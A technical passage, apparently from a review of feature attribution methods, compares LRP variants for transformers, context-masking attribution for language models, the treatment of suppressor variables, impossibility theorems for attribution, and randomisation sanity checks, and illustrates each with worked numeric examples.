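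| | SST: correlation with leave-one-out | SST: removal gap | IMDB: correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB: removal gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0.78 | 1 | 3.14 |

On SST, CP-LRP matches leave-one-out better, while AttnLRP has a slightly larger gap in insertion and deletion tests. On IMDB, CP-LRP has the larger gap, and the two methods match leave-one-out about equally well. The paper's summary presents the SST pattern as a general result.

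In the bottom row, leave-one-out has a smaller removal gap than either LRP method, and on IMDB its gap is less than half as large. A long review probably contains many words that express the same opinion, so removing any one of them changes little, as with the smoke detectors. The removal test takes out many words together, which reveals evidence that leave-one-out misses. A weak correlation with leave-one-out therefore doesn't prove that an attribution is unfaithful.

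It is still odd that CP-LRP came closer to leave-one-out on SST, because it ignores changes in attention and leave-one-out doesn't. When a token disappears, the softmax shares its weight among the remaining tokens. In the earlier example, removing the token with value 4 leaves all the weight on the token with value 8:

| | Token with value 4 | Token with value 8 |
|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 3 | 2 |
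| AttnLRP | 1.29 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out, attention fixed | 3 | 2 |
| Leave-one-out, attention recomputed | −3 | 1 |

(AttnLRP's remaining −0.21 goes to the token that supplied the query.)

CP-LRP gives exactly the effect of removing each value while the attention weights stay the same. AttnLRP also estimates the shift in attention, using the slope of the softmax at the current scores. But removing a token is like lowering its score to minus infinity, and the slope poorly predicts the effect of such a large change. Here AttnLRP's estimate of the shift has the right direction but is much too small. Results from You and colleagues suggest that, on short sentences, this estimate can be worse than making no estimate.

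*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) proposes testing attributions twice, once with attention recomputed after each change and once with it fixed. This seems sensible, because the first test measures what the model would do without a word, while the second measures what the word contributed to this particular prediction.

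The two attention rules can also be combined. You et al. switched off the softmax rule in only some of BERT's 12 layers. On SST, keeping it in the first layer alone gave a correlation of 0.52 with leave-one-out, which matches CP-LRP, and a removal gap of 0.98, which is better than either method alone. So there is no strict trade-off between the two measures. However, that single layer raised the gap from 0.79 to 0.98, and no such jump appeared on IMDB, so I wouldn't put much weight on this combination.

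### Relevance for word order

Attention by itself ignores word order, so transformers add information about each token's position. Some add a learned position vector to each token's input vector. Many recent language models instead rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position.

Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, point out that earlier versions of LRP ignored the relevance of these positions. For a learned position vector P and token vector E, they divide the relevance of the sum in proportion to its parts:

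R(P) = P / (P + E) × R(P + E)

If E is 3, P is 1 and their sum has a relevance of 4, the position gets 1. For rotated queries and keys, they treat the rotation as one factor of a product and give it half the relevance of each rotated query or key. They then add a token's position relevance from every layer to its ordinary relevance.

On LLaMa 2-7B with film reviews, the method raised the main removal score from AttnLRP's 0.779 to 0.796. On LLaMa 3-8B, it raised the score from 0.365 to 0.377 for multiple-choice questions, where position relevance alone scored 0.374, and from 0.559 to 0.562 for predicting the next word. For the small model Tiny-LLaMa, the full method improved another error measure by about 39%. The 51% improvement that the paper reports for its method came from the position-only version.

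Positions were added to restore conservation, but it isn't clear that these gains come from restoring it. The last step keeps only positive relevance, so the final scores no longer add up to the output. When Bakish and colleagues changed how this step combines the layers, the score on film reviews fell to 0.759, below AttnLRP's.

### Vision transformers with other kinds of layers

Many vision transformers don't compare every patch with every other. Swin, for example, compares patches within small windows and merges neighbouring patches as the signal moves up the network. Deriving new LRP rules for each design would take a lot of work. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, reduce the layers to four types of operation, with one rule for each:

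- For weighted sums with fixed weights, including patch merging, HiLRP uses the γ-rule.
- For products of two quantities that depend on the input, it holds one factor fixed, as CP-LRP does.
- For normalisation and gates, it holds the divisor or the gate fixed.
- For operations that only rearrange numbers, it moves the relevance along with them.

*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) also aims to avoid separate rules for each architecture. Its method, DynamicLRP, works backwards through the graph of operations that the software records while running the network.

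Nishankar and colleagues compared HiLRP with AttnLRP on five vision transformers. They checked how closely the total relevance at the input matched the logit, and used the pointing game to test how well the maps located the object.

| Model | AttnLRP: total ÷ logit | AttnLRP: hits | HiLRP: total ÷ logit | HiLRP: hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 3.08 | 98% | 0.77 | 96% |
| PVT-v2-b2 | 0.00 | 80% | 0.38 | 98% |
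| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.00 | 84% | 0.13 | 96% |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.00 | 93% | 0.35 | 97% |
| MaxViT-S | 0.00 | 89% | 0.16 | 96% |

AttnLRP has no rules for some layers, so the software uses the plain gradient for them. A single normalisation layer without its special rule is enough to bring the total relevance to zero, and the software gives no error message. The maps still find the object most of the time, so nobody would notice the fault by looking at them. Comparing the total relevance with the logit is an easy check that would catch it.

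HiLRP's own totals are only 13% to 77% of the logit, and at the low end it is hard to call the map a decomposition of the prediction. Nishankar and colleagues prove that the individual operations conserve relevance, apart from biases and stabilising constants, and attribute the deviation at the pixels to the γ-rule in the first layers.

They also tested the two attention rules. AttnLRP's softmax rule retained 0.29 of the relevance, compared with 0.82 for CP-LRP's rule, but it located objects better on ViT-B. HiLRP uses CP-LRP's rule by default, so it conserves more relevance but produces less sharp maps.

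Locating objects is a weak test on these photographs because most of the objects are large and central. On two other measures of how well a method locates objects, a fixed blob in the middle of the image beat every method. Agreement with estimated Shapley values is better evidence. HiLRP's rank correlations with them were 0.53, 0.53 and 0.42 on three models, compared with 0.52, 0.45 and 0.08 for Grad-CAM. With only 50 images, just the difference on the third model was clearly larger than the noise.

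### Relevance inside a language model

Since LRP also scores hidden units, it can help locate the parts of a model that produce a particular behaviour. Achtibat and colleagues prompted the language model Phi-1.5 with "The ice bear lives in the", and it continued with "Arctic". AttnLRP picked out a neuron that responds to text about cold places. When they switched that neuron off and strongly activated one linked to sweets, the model continued a similar prompt with "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". The neurons clearly affect the output, but one example can't show how often the method finds such neurons.

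Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, tested this use of LRP more systematically. The standard way to measure a component's effect is *activation patching*: run the model on two prompts, copy the component's activity from one run into the other, and see how the output changes. This takes a separate run for every component. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects together by multiplying each change in activity by the gradient. RelP replaces the gradient with a coefficient from LRP:

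estimated effect = (activity on the other prompt − activity on this prompt) × LRP coefficient

RelP's calculation resembles DeepLIFT's product of a difference and a multiplier, but RelP computes its coefficient from only one of the two prompts. Like CP-LRP, it holds attention weights and normalisation factors constant. It needs two forward passes and one backward pass.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the estimates with actual patching on 100 pairs of prompts and eight models with up to 7 billion parameters. One prompt in a pair might be "Then, Tom and Anna went to the park. Tom gave a ball to", which the model should continue with "Anna". The other prompt swapped the two people's roles. For the outputs of the feed-forward layers in GPT-2 Large, attribution patching had a correlation of 0.006 with the real effects, while RelP reached 0.956.

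This is some of the strongest evidence for LRP's rules in transformers, because the comparison is with a real intervention that takes its replacement activity from a normal sentence. The gains were smaller for the outputs of attention layers, possibly because holding attention weights constant gives a component no credit for changing where later layers attend. The task also has a one-word answer and a natural counterpart for every prompt, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues leave free-form text to future work.

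### Masking the context of a language model

Masking needs no rules for attention, but it is slow. *ContextCite* (2024) reduces the cost by scoring larger pieces of text. It estimates which parts of a supplied text, such as a news article, led a language model to write a particular statement:

1. Divide the text into sources, such as sentences.
2. Keep or remove each source at random, and repeat this many times.
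3. For each shortened text, compute the probability p that the model assigns to the original statement, without generating a new answer.
4. Convert p to ln(p / (1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit and so suits a linear model better.
5. Fit a linear model to these numbers, as LIME does, with a penalty (Lasso) that sets many of the scores to zero.

The penalty helps because a statement usually depends on only a few sources. *ContextCite* tested this with Llama-3-8B on 1,000 news articles and 1,000 questions, counting a source as relevant if removing it changed a statement's probability by a factor of at least two. Since few sources were relevant, a small number of runs was enough to fit the linear model well.

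*AttriBoT* (2024), which speeds up leave-one-out scoring of sources, describes ContextCite as another way to approximate leave-one-out scores. But ContextCite's scores can differ a lot from leave-one-out scores when sources repeat each other. Suppose either of two passages alone raises the probability of an answer from 0.1 to 0.9, and having both raises it no further. Leave-one-out gives each passage a score of 0. If ContextCite keeps each passage half the time, a fit without the penalty gives each one its Banzhaf value, about 2.2 on the log-odds scale. AttriBoT can also use a smaller model in place of the one it explains, but its scores are less faithful the smaller that model is.

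*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) applies ContextCite's procedure to single tokens. This gives finer detail, but removing individual tokens can leave ungrammatical text that the model rarely saw in training. To avoid this, ReAGent replaces words with plausible alternatives from a second language model, while AtMan leaves the text unchanged and reduces the attention a token receives. In Achtibat and colleagues' tests, AtMan's top token fell inside the correct answer 86% of the time on Mixtral, but on film reviews its ranking did slightly worse than a random one.

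### Long answers and reasoning

A transformer that generates text produces one token at a time, and each token depends on the prompt and the tokens before it, so the full answer has no single logit to explain. Huang and Chan compute a separate attribution for each generated token and then combine them. On Llama and Mistral models, their gradient-based method did well when the test removed high-scoring words, but no method was consistently best at finding a set of words sufficient to preserve the output.

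Allouche and Keshet (2026), in *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, applied AttnLRP at every step to models that answer questions about images or sound. They found that when an answer contradicted the image or recording, the image or audio tokens tended to have lower relevance. They then adjusted the keys and values at each step to raise that relevance, while keeping the model's predictions close to the originals. On a test of whether models can tell if an object is in a photograph, LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy rose from 79.8% to 87.9%.

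That improvement suggests the relevance scores track something the model uses, although the adjustment may change other things besides relevance. When the same model wrote captions, the share of sentences mentioning an object that wasn't there fell from 52% to 42.7%. The model also mentioned fewer of the objects that were there (recall fell from 75.2% to 72%), so some of the gain may come from more cautious captions.

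Attribution is also harder when a model writes out its reasoning. If a model works out a sum in several written steps, the final number may depend mostly on the last step, which already contains the result. An attribution for that number could highlight the last step and assign almost no relevance to the original question, even though the question determined every step. Removing an earlier step may also change little if a later one repeats its result. ContextCite's procedure could treat the written steps as sources. However, the tests described here mostly used class labels, single words, short answers, summaries and captions, so they are weak evidence of how well any of these methods would explain a long chain of reasoning.

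## What can an attribution tell you about a model, even in principle?

Leave-one-out scores, Shapley values and gradients often disagree about which features matter, even when someone computes all of them exactly. Part of the reason is that "the model uses this feature" can mean at least four things:

- Removing the feature changes the output.
- Changing the feature slightly changes the output.
- Adding the feature changes the output on average, over different combinations of the other features.
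- The feature carries information about the right answer.

Here are some cases in which these come apart. Removing a feature means setting it to 0.

| Feature | Removal matters | Small changes matter | Matters on average | Carries information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One smoke detector, when both read 1 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A smoke detector that reads 2, when the other reads 0 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
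| x in the model y = x² − x, when x = 1 | No | Yes | No | Depends on the data |
| A noise reading that the model subtracts from another reading | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A feature that the model ignores but that correlates with the answer | No | No | No | Yes |

People disagree about which of these columns an attribution should match, and much of the argument has been about noise readings.

### Noise that the model subtracts

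Suppose one sensor picks up a signal mixed with noise, and another picks up only the noise:

x₁ = signal + noise

x₂ = noise

In this example, a model predicts a signal that is either 1 or −1. Input x₁ is the signal plus noise, and x₂ is the same noise alone. The model y = x₁ − x₂ is always right, but x₂ by itself can't predict the signal, because the noise is unrelated to it. Statisticians call a feature like x₂ a *suppressor*.

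If the signal is 1 and the noise is 3, then x₁ = 4, x₂ = 3 and the output is 1. Setting x₂ to 0 changes the output to 4, so the leave-one-out score of x₂ is −3. With a baseline of zeros, DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and Shapley values all give 4 to x₁ and −3 to x₂. Gradient × input and LRP's z-rule give the same scores. RISE gives 2.5 and −1 if it hides each input half the time, and subtracting the background level turns these into 4 and −3.

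LRP's z⁺-rule gives x₂ a score of 0 here, but only by luck. If the noise is −3 instead, x₁ is −2 and x₂ is −3, so they contribute −2 and 3 to the output. The z⁺-rule ignores the negative contribution and gives all the relevance to x₂, which is only noise.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) works out the more general case in which the noise in the two sensors is only partly correlated. The best linear classifier still uses x₂, and can give it more than twice the weight of x₁. The paper's formulas show that LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and several other methods all give the suppressor a nonzero score. An earlier benchmark, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), had found the same problem experimentally.

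A few methods do give x₂ a score of 0, and they all use statistics of the training data as well as the model. One of them, Pattern, scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. In the sensor example the output equals the signal, so x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0.

Filling in missing features with realistic values doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3. If we know only that x₁ = 4, the expected signal is about 0.42, and learning x₂ raises it to 1. If we know only x₂, the expected signal is 0. Averaging each feature's contribution over the two orders gives x₁ a Shapley value of 0.71 and x₂ 0.29. The suppressor still gets credit, but its score is now positive instead of negative.

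### Does the model use the noise?

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that a feature should get a nonzero score only if it is statistically associated with the right answer, because people could otherwise draw the wrong conclusion from the score. Suppose a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a good model may use age to correct for that. A doctor who sees a high score for age could easily conclude that age is a risk factor. Similarly, a hiring model might give weight to an applicant's sex to remove its influence on other features, and an auditor could mistake this for discrimination. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature salience* that a watermark unrelated to the class of a photograph can act as a suppressor, because a good model has to discount it to recognise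 what is underneath.

Haufe and colleagues question whether the model uses x₂ at all. If the noise itself rises from 3 to 5, x₁ becomes 6 and x₂ becomes 5, so the output is still 1. The output changes only if someone alters x₂ without changing x₁.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give an example of a negative score that could lead to a bad decision. A model predicts whether a patient has diabetes from a blood glucose reading and the grams of carbohydrate the patient ate at breakfast before the test. In their formula, glucose is on average 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes. With the noise and disease rate they assume, a reading of 135 after 60 grams means a 66% chance of diabetes. After 110 grams, the chance is below 0.1%, because the breakfast accounts for the high reading. A good model therefore gives a big breakfast a negative score,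 but this is not evidence that big breakfasts prevent diabetes.

The proposed remedy, cc-Shapley, measures how breakfast relates to diabetes when someone sets the glucose level artificially, so that breakfast no longer helps to explain the glucose level. Breakfast then gets a score of 0. The calculation requires a diagram of what causes what, which users often won't have.

On the other hand, the model depends on x₂ to get the right answer. If the signal is −1 and the noise is 3, x₁ is 2 and the output is −1. Without x₂ the output would be 2, which has the wrong sign. A score of 0 would hide this from an engineer who wants to know what happens when the second sensor fails.

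Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) think the right choice depends on the purpose. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, they compare two kinds of Shapley values. *Interventional* values replace missing features without regard to the visible ones. For a linear model, this amounts to using the average input as the baseline, so x₂ gets −1 × (3 − 0) = −3. Any feature the model ignores gets 0. *Observational* values, also called conditional values, replace missing features with what is likely given the visible ones. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths without using body mass index, and the observational values still gave the index some importance.

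They tested both kinds on two tasks:

- In the first, a model predicted whether borrowers would default. The researchers set each applicant's highest-scoring features to their average values, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking.
- In the second, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and trained a sparse linear model (Lasso) to predict it. The observational ranking found more of the 40 genes, because it shared credit among correlated genes when the model had picked only one.

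The loan result was almost guaranteed, because the test measured the same thing as the scores. In a linear model, the interventional value is exactly how much the prediction changes when a feature moves to its average. The test also measured only the predicted risk, and Haufe and colleagues warn that changing an input may not change the applicant's real chance of repaying. The gene result is more informative, but it shows that observational values can help people learn about the data, which is different from explaining the model.

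*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) likewise recommends interventional values for explaining a model and conditional values for exploring data. But computing interventional values can involve running the model on unrealistic inputs. In the sensor example, x₁ = 4 with x₂ = 0 would require a signal of 4, which never occurs.

Requiring association has a cost too. Suppose two features are independent coin flips, recorded as 1 or −1, and the right answer is their product. Together they determine the answer, but neither is associated with it alone, so under Haufe and colleagues' requirement both would have to get 0. Martin and Haufe accept that single-feature association is not enough for this reason. (Their own example records the flips as 0 or 1, and then each feature is associated with the product.)

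A score of −3 for x₂ is reasonable as a description of the network, but misleading when people read it as a fact about the signal. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that most attribution methods aim to find the features a model uses, but they argue that debugging, scientific discovery and medical decisions usually require more than that.

### The same scores for opposite behaviour

Attributions can fail even on simple questions about the network. Suppose we want to know whether the output will rise or fall if a feature goes up a little. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that no method with both of the following properties can reliably answer this for networks in general:

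- Completeness: the scores add up to the output minus the average output over the baseline, which can be one input or many.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, then each feature's score is the one it would get if its own function were the whole model.

Interventional SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. For a sum of this kind, the two properties completely determine the scores:

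score of feature j = fⱼ(xⱼ) − average of fⱼ over the baseline

The formula uses the function's value at the actual input and its average over the baseline, but not its slope. Here are four models, each with a single input, explained at x = 1 with a baseline of 0.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Score of x | Output as x rises slightly above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = x | 0 | 1 | 1 | Rises |
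| y = 3x up to x = 0.5, then 2 − x | 0 | 1 | 1 | Falls |
| y = min(1, 2x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | Stays the same |
| y = max(x, 1 − x) | 1 | 1 | 0 | Rises |

A score of 1 is compatible with all three directions, and a feature with a score of 0 can still affect the output. None of these models is unusual. For x ≥ 0, two ReLU units are enough to build the falling one: y = 3 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 0.5).

Bilodeau and colleagues state the result in terms of a statistical test. The null hypothesis might be that the output rises with the feature, and the alternative that it falls. The user sees only the attribution and applies some rule, which may involve chance, to decide whether to reject the null hypothesis. The rule's *specificity* is its probability of keeping the null hypothesis when it is true. Its *sensitivity* is its probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when the alternative is true. Both are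 worst-case figures, taken over all the models that fit each hypothesis. The theorem is that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip gives a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5. Always rejecting gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. By the theorem, no rule can guarantee a better trade-off than these.

The first two models in the table are enough to prove it for this example. Suppose the user's rule rejects the null hypothesis with probability r when the score is 1. On the rising model, the rule is right with probability 1 − r, so its specificity is at most 1 − r. On the falling model, it is right with probability r, so its sensitivity is at most r. Sensitivity and specificity therefore add up to at most 1.

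Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs exist for any input and for any two kinds of local behaviour the user wants to tell apart. They assume that the possible models include piecewise linear functions, as ReLU networks do, and that the baseline reaches beyond the range of changes the user is asking about. The theorem doesn't apply if the user knows that the model is linear.

The theorem rules out a guarantee about a certain kind of inference from SHAP and integrated gradients scores. Both methods satisfy completeness and linearity, so *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) overstates the theorem by calling it a proof that the two properties cannot coexist. Sarpong and Commey also overstate it by calling it a proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

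Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis of cancer trials by Ruishan Liu and colleagues, which took a Shapley value near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival results. But a Shapley value averages a rule's effect over combinations of the other rules, so it can also be near zero when the rule helps in some combinations and hurts in others.

The plain gradient gives the right direction for all four models in the table. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it reliably detects whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change in a feature. For larger changes it too can fail, as it does when both smoke detectors are on.

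### Tests on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, using five datasets of tables and three of images. They trained ten networks on each dataset and explained 20 examples per network. To find the true effect of a feature, they ran the network on 20 copies of the example in which the feature moved up or down by as much as 10% of its range. They then checked whether the attributions could answer two questions:

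- Does raising the feature give a higher average output than lowering it? This matters for *recourse*, meaning advice on how to get a different decision.
- Does the output vary unusually strongly with the feature? This matters for finding *spurious features*, which a model ought to ignore.

SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all cases. The gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to random guessing on images.

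The recourse test put SHAP and integrated gradients at a disadvantage because it interpreted a high score as a sign that raising the feature raises the output. This interpretation can be wrong even for a linear model. If a feature has a weight of 2, a value of 1 and a baseline of 3, its score is 2 × (1 − 3) = −4, but raising it still raises the output. Dividing the score by the feature's difference from the baseline, as DeepLIFT does to get its multipliers, would fix this error. The same problem may explain why integrated gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with its average, since no value can be below the minimum. Bilodeau and colleagues chose this interpretation because other researchers use it, so the results are a fair warning about common practice, but they don't show how well a more careful user would do.

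The image tests have a different limitation, because they evaluated single pixels and people normally use a saliency map to find regions. A map could be useless for predicting the effect of one pixel and still show roughly where the animal is.

### Worst cases and average cases

The theorem shows only that some networks will defeat any rule, and such networks could be rare in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues respond with an average-case result for a very simple family of models:

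f(x) = axⁿ − x

They draw a at random from a standard normal distribution and explain the output at x = 1. For n = 2, the slope there is 2a − 1, so the output rises with x when a is above 0.5. In their proof, the attribution is a(1 − m) − 1, where m is the average of x² over the baseline. They take m to be between 0.5 and 1, so the attribution is positive only when a is above some number that is at least 2. Between 0.5 and that number, the output rises but the attribution is negative. This happens at least 28.6% of the time. (They state the result for any n of 2 or more as a wrong sign at least a quarter of the time.)

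The attribution's error rate of 29% is only slightly better than the 30.9% a user would get by ignoring it and always guessing that the output falls.

However, the proof also assumes that x averages 0 over the baseline, a condition missing from the stated result. A baseline split evenly between −0.9 and 0.9 meets this condition, yet the sign is then wrong about 31% of the time. With a single baseline of 0.9, it is wrong only about 1% of the time, because comparing the outputs at 0.9 and 1 is nearly the same as measuring the slope. A baseline close to the input is therefore better for studying small changes, and an all-black image or the average of the training data will often be too far away.

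The theorem shows that completeness and linearity, which people often cite as reasons to trust a method, give no assurance about how the model behaves near the input. We can't learn from the theorem or this calculation how often attributions mislead people about ordinary trained networks. The experiments are better evidence on that, despite their limitations.

### What this means for DeepLIFT, LRP and RISE

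Bilodeau and colleagues did not analyse DeepLIFT or LRP, and they mention RISE only in passing. DeepLIFT is complete, but whether it is linear depends on how the network is wired. Consider these two expressions:

F = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

G = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

F and G are always equal, so a network that computes y = x₁ + F − G always outputs x₁. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, with a reference of zeros, a complete and linear method must give x₁ a score of 3 and x₂ a score of 0. For F, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives x₁ a score of 1.5 and x₂ a score of −0.5, but for G it gives them 2 and −1. The totals are 2.5 for x₁ (3 + 1.5 − 2) and 0.5 for x₂ (−0.5 + 1), so DeepLIFT gives credit to an input that never affects the output.

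So the theorem as it stands doesn't apply to DeepLIFT, but the argument behind it does. In a network with one input, completeness alone fixes the score, so DeepLIFT can't distinguish the rising model from the falling one. We can check the other methods on the same pair of models, again at x = 1 and with 0 as the baseline or fill value.

| Method | Rising model, y = x | Falling model |
|---|---|---|
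| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Shapley values, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT | 1 | 1 |
| LRP, z-rule | 1 | −1 |
| LRP, z⁺-rule | 1 | 1 |
| RISE | 1 | 1 |

LRP isn't complete in the theorem's sense, because it divides up the output itself instead of the difference from a baseline. Under the z-rule, the two hidden units of the falling model have relevances of 3 and −2. The first passes 3 to x, and the second passes −4 to x and 2 to its bias, so x ends up with −1. That score has the right direction only because the z-rule matches gradient × input here, so the z-rule has the gradient's weaknesses too.

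The z⁺-rule leaves out the second unit, whose contribution is negative, and gives x a score of 1. If users redistribute the bias's relevance to the inputs, the z-rule also gives 1 for both models, because x is the only input.

RISE isn't complete either, but it has a more basic limitation. If we ignore the blending at the edges of its masks, it runs the model only on inputs where each pixel is either unchanged or replaced by the fill value. Two models that agree on all of those inputs must get the same map, however differently they behave on other inputs. Occlusion and KernelSHAP share this limitation when they use a single fill value. Bilodeau and colleagues include RISE among the methods that have done better than SHAP and integrated gradients on many tasks, but point out that nobody has established mathematically when such methods are reliable.

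### Running the model instead

If the question is what happens when a feature changes, the user can simply change it and run the model. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse this for spurious features. The user tries n random changes within a chosen range and concludes that the model is sensitive if the output ever rises. If the feature has no effect, this test never raises a false alarm. For a single feature, they give the chance of detecting a real effect as

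1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ

where ε is the smallest effect worth detecting, δ is the size of the range, and L is a limit on how steeply the output can change. With an effect of 1%, a range of 5% and L = 1, five runs would detect the effect 92% of the time.

The number of model runs needed rises steeply with the number of features tested together, because an effect might appear only when they all change in a particular way. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs are enough to detect the effect over 90% of the time. That is only a few times as many as RISE uses for one map.

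This estimate is too optimistic for the worst case because the formula applies only when the effect is largest somewhere in the middle of the range, with room on both sides. If the effect appears only when every feature is near the end of its range, the term 2ε / Lδ becomes ε / Lδ. One feature would then need only 11 runs, but ten features together would need about 22 million. Users also rarely know L for a real network. Direct testing therefore works best for narrow questions, such as whether a loan decision changes if income rises by $5,000.

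People have to decide what they want to know before they can ask a narrow question, and explainability research often skips this step. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to survey 617 papers on explaining machine learning models. Of these, 77% proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve. In a separate survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, 44% said one of their main difficulties was not knowing how to check the quality of an explanation.

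### When two features are nearly interchangeable

Caraker and colleagues prove a different kind of impossibility, about ranking features by their overall importance to a model. Suppose a lender's data includes income and the ratio of debt to income, which are strongly correlated. Training the same kind of model twice with different random seeds might produce one model that relies mostly on income and another that relies mostly on the ratio, with about equal accuracy. We might want a ranking to be

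- faithful, so that it matches what each model relies on,
- stable, so that it stays the same when someone retrains the model, and
- complete, which here means that it always places one feature above the other (and has nothing to do with scores adding up).

No ranking can have all three properties. A faithful ranking puts income first for one model and the ratio first for the other, so it isn't stable. A stable ranking must either get the order wrong for one of the models or tie the two features.

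The proof needs just one assumption, that equally good models rank the two features in opposite orders. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof by computer and show that the assumption holds when the training process treats the two features symmetrically. Their numerical results need more assumptions. For example, they calculate that gradient-boosted trees exaggerate the importance of whichever feature they happen to split on first by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the features (about 2.8 when ρ is 0.8). This calculation assumes that a feature's importance is proportional to how often the trees split on it, so it doesn't carry over to neural networks.

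Caraker and colleagues suggest training many models and averaging their importance scores. This gives stable results, with ties between interchangeable features. But the average may not describe any individual model, including the one the lender uses.

The reason a lender gives for refusing a loan could depend on the random seed, as they also warn, but that doesn't make the reason wrong. If the lender's model relies on income, then income correctly explains that model's decision, even if a retrained model would have relied on the ratio. In this case, a faithful attribution should change when retraining changes which input the model relies on.

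## Do the explanations change when the model changes?

An explanation of a network should depend on the network. If we overwrite the trained weights with random numbers, the predictions become worthless, and a method that still produces the same map can't have been showing what the network learned. Julius Adebayo and colleagues turned this idea into two tests in 2018. Several popular methods, including some forms of LRP, have since done poorly on the tests, but other researchers have found faults in the tests.

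### Random weights and shuffled labels

The *model randomisation* test replaces the model's weights with random values, usually layer by layer from the output towards the input, and produces a new map after each layer. An attribution method fails the test if its map hardly changes.

The *data randomisation* test trains a second network on the same images with shuffled labels. This network can memorise its training images, but it can't learn what distinguishes, say, an 8 from other digits, so its maps should differ from those of a properly trained network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a mammogram. If the map looks the same for a network trained on random diagnoses, it can't show the real reason for a diagnosis.

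The original study ran both tests on image classifiers. The plain gradient passed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals as they pass backward through the network, failed both tests, as did its combination with Grad-CAM. Guided backpropagation produces much cleaner maps than the gradient, so anyone choosing between the two by eye would probably have picked guided backpropagation.

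The study compared the failing methods to an edge detector, a program that marks where an image's brightness changes abruptly. An edge detector uses no trained network, but its output can look like a sensible explanation because edges often outline the object.

A gradient map can mark edges even when the network is untrained. Suppose a row of six pixels has the values 5, 5, 5, 0, 0, 0. A convolutional layer with random weights computes ReLU(left − 2 × right) for each pair of neighbours, and the network outputs the sum. In the bright half, each unit receives 5 − 10 = −5 and outputs 0. In the dark half, each unit receives 0. Only the unit that straddles the edge is active, so the gradient is 0, 0, 1, −2, 0, 0, which is nonzero only at the two pixels on either side of the edge.

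### How similar is too similar?

The tests need a number for how alike two maps are. A common choice is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures A and B window by window:

SSIM = (2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

Here μ is the mean score in the window, σ² the variance, σ_AB the covariance between the two maps, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. Identical maps get a value of 1. Spearman's rank correlation is another option, and measures how similarly the two maps rank the pixels.

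The result of a randomisation test can depend on whether the scores keep their signs. Suppose four pixels have values 0, 0, 8 and 9, and randomisation changes the gradient from (1, −2, 1, −1) to (2, 1, −1, 1). Gradient × input then changes from (0, 0, 8, −9) to (0, 0, −8, 9). These two maps are opposites, but they become identical if we take absolute values before comparing them, as the original study did in some of its comparisons. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, cite a reply by the developers of integrated gradients, who found that their method passes the test when signs are kept and fails when they are removed.

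Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, measured how much of the similarity comes from multiplying by the input. They ran integrated gradients on an image network with and without the multiplication. As they randomised the layers, SSIM was only about half as high without it. They expect the same effect in gradient × input and DeepLIFT, which also multiply by the input or its difference from the baseline. But how similar the maps appear also depends on the measure, since the rank correlation fell to about zero for both versions of integrated gradients as soon as they randomised the last layer.

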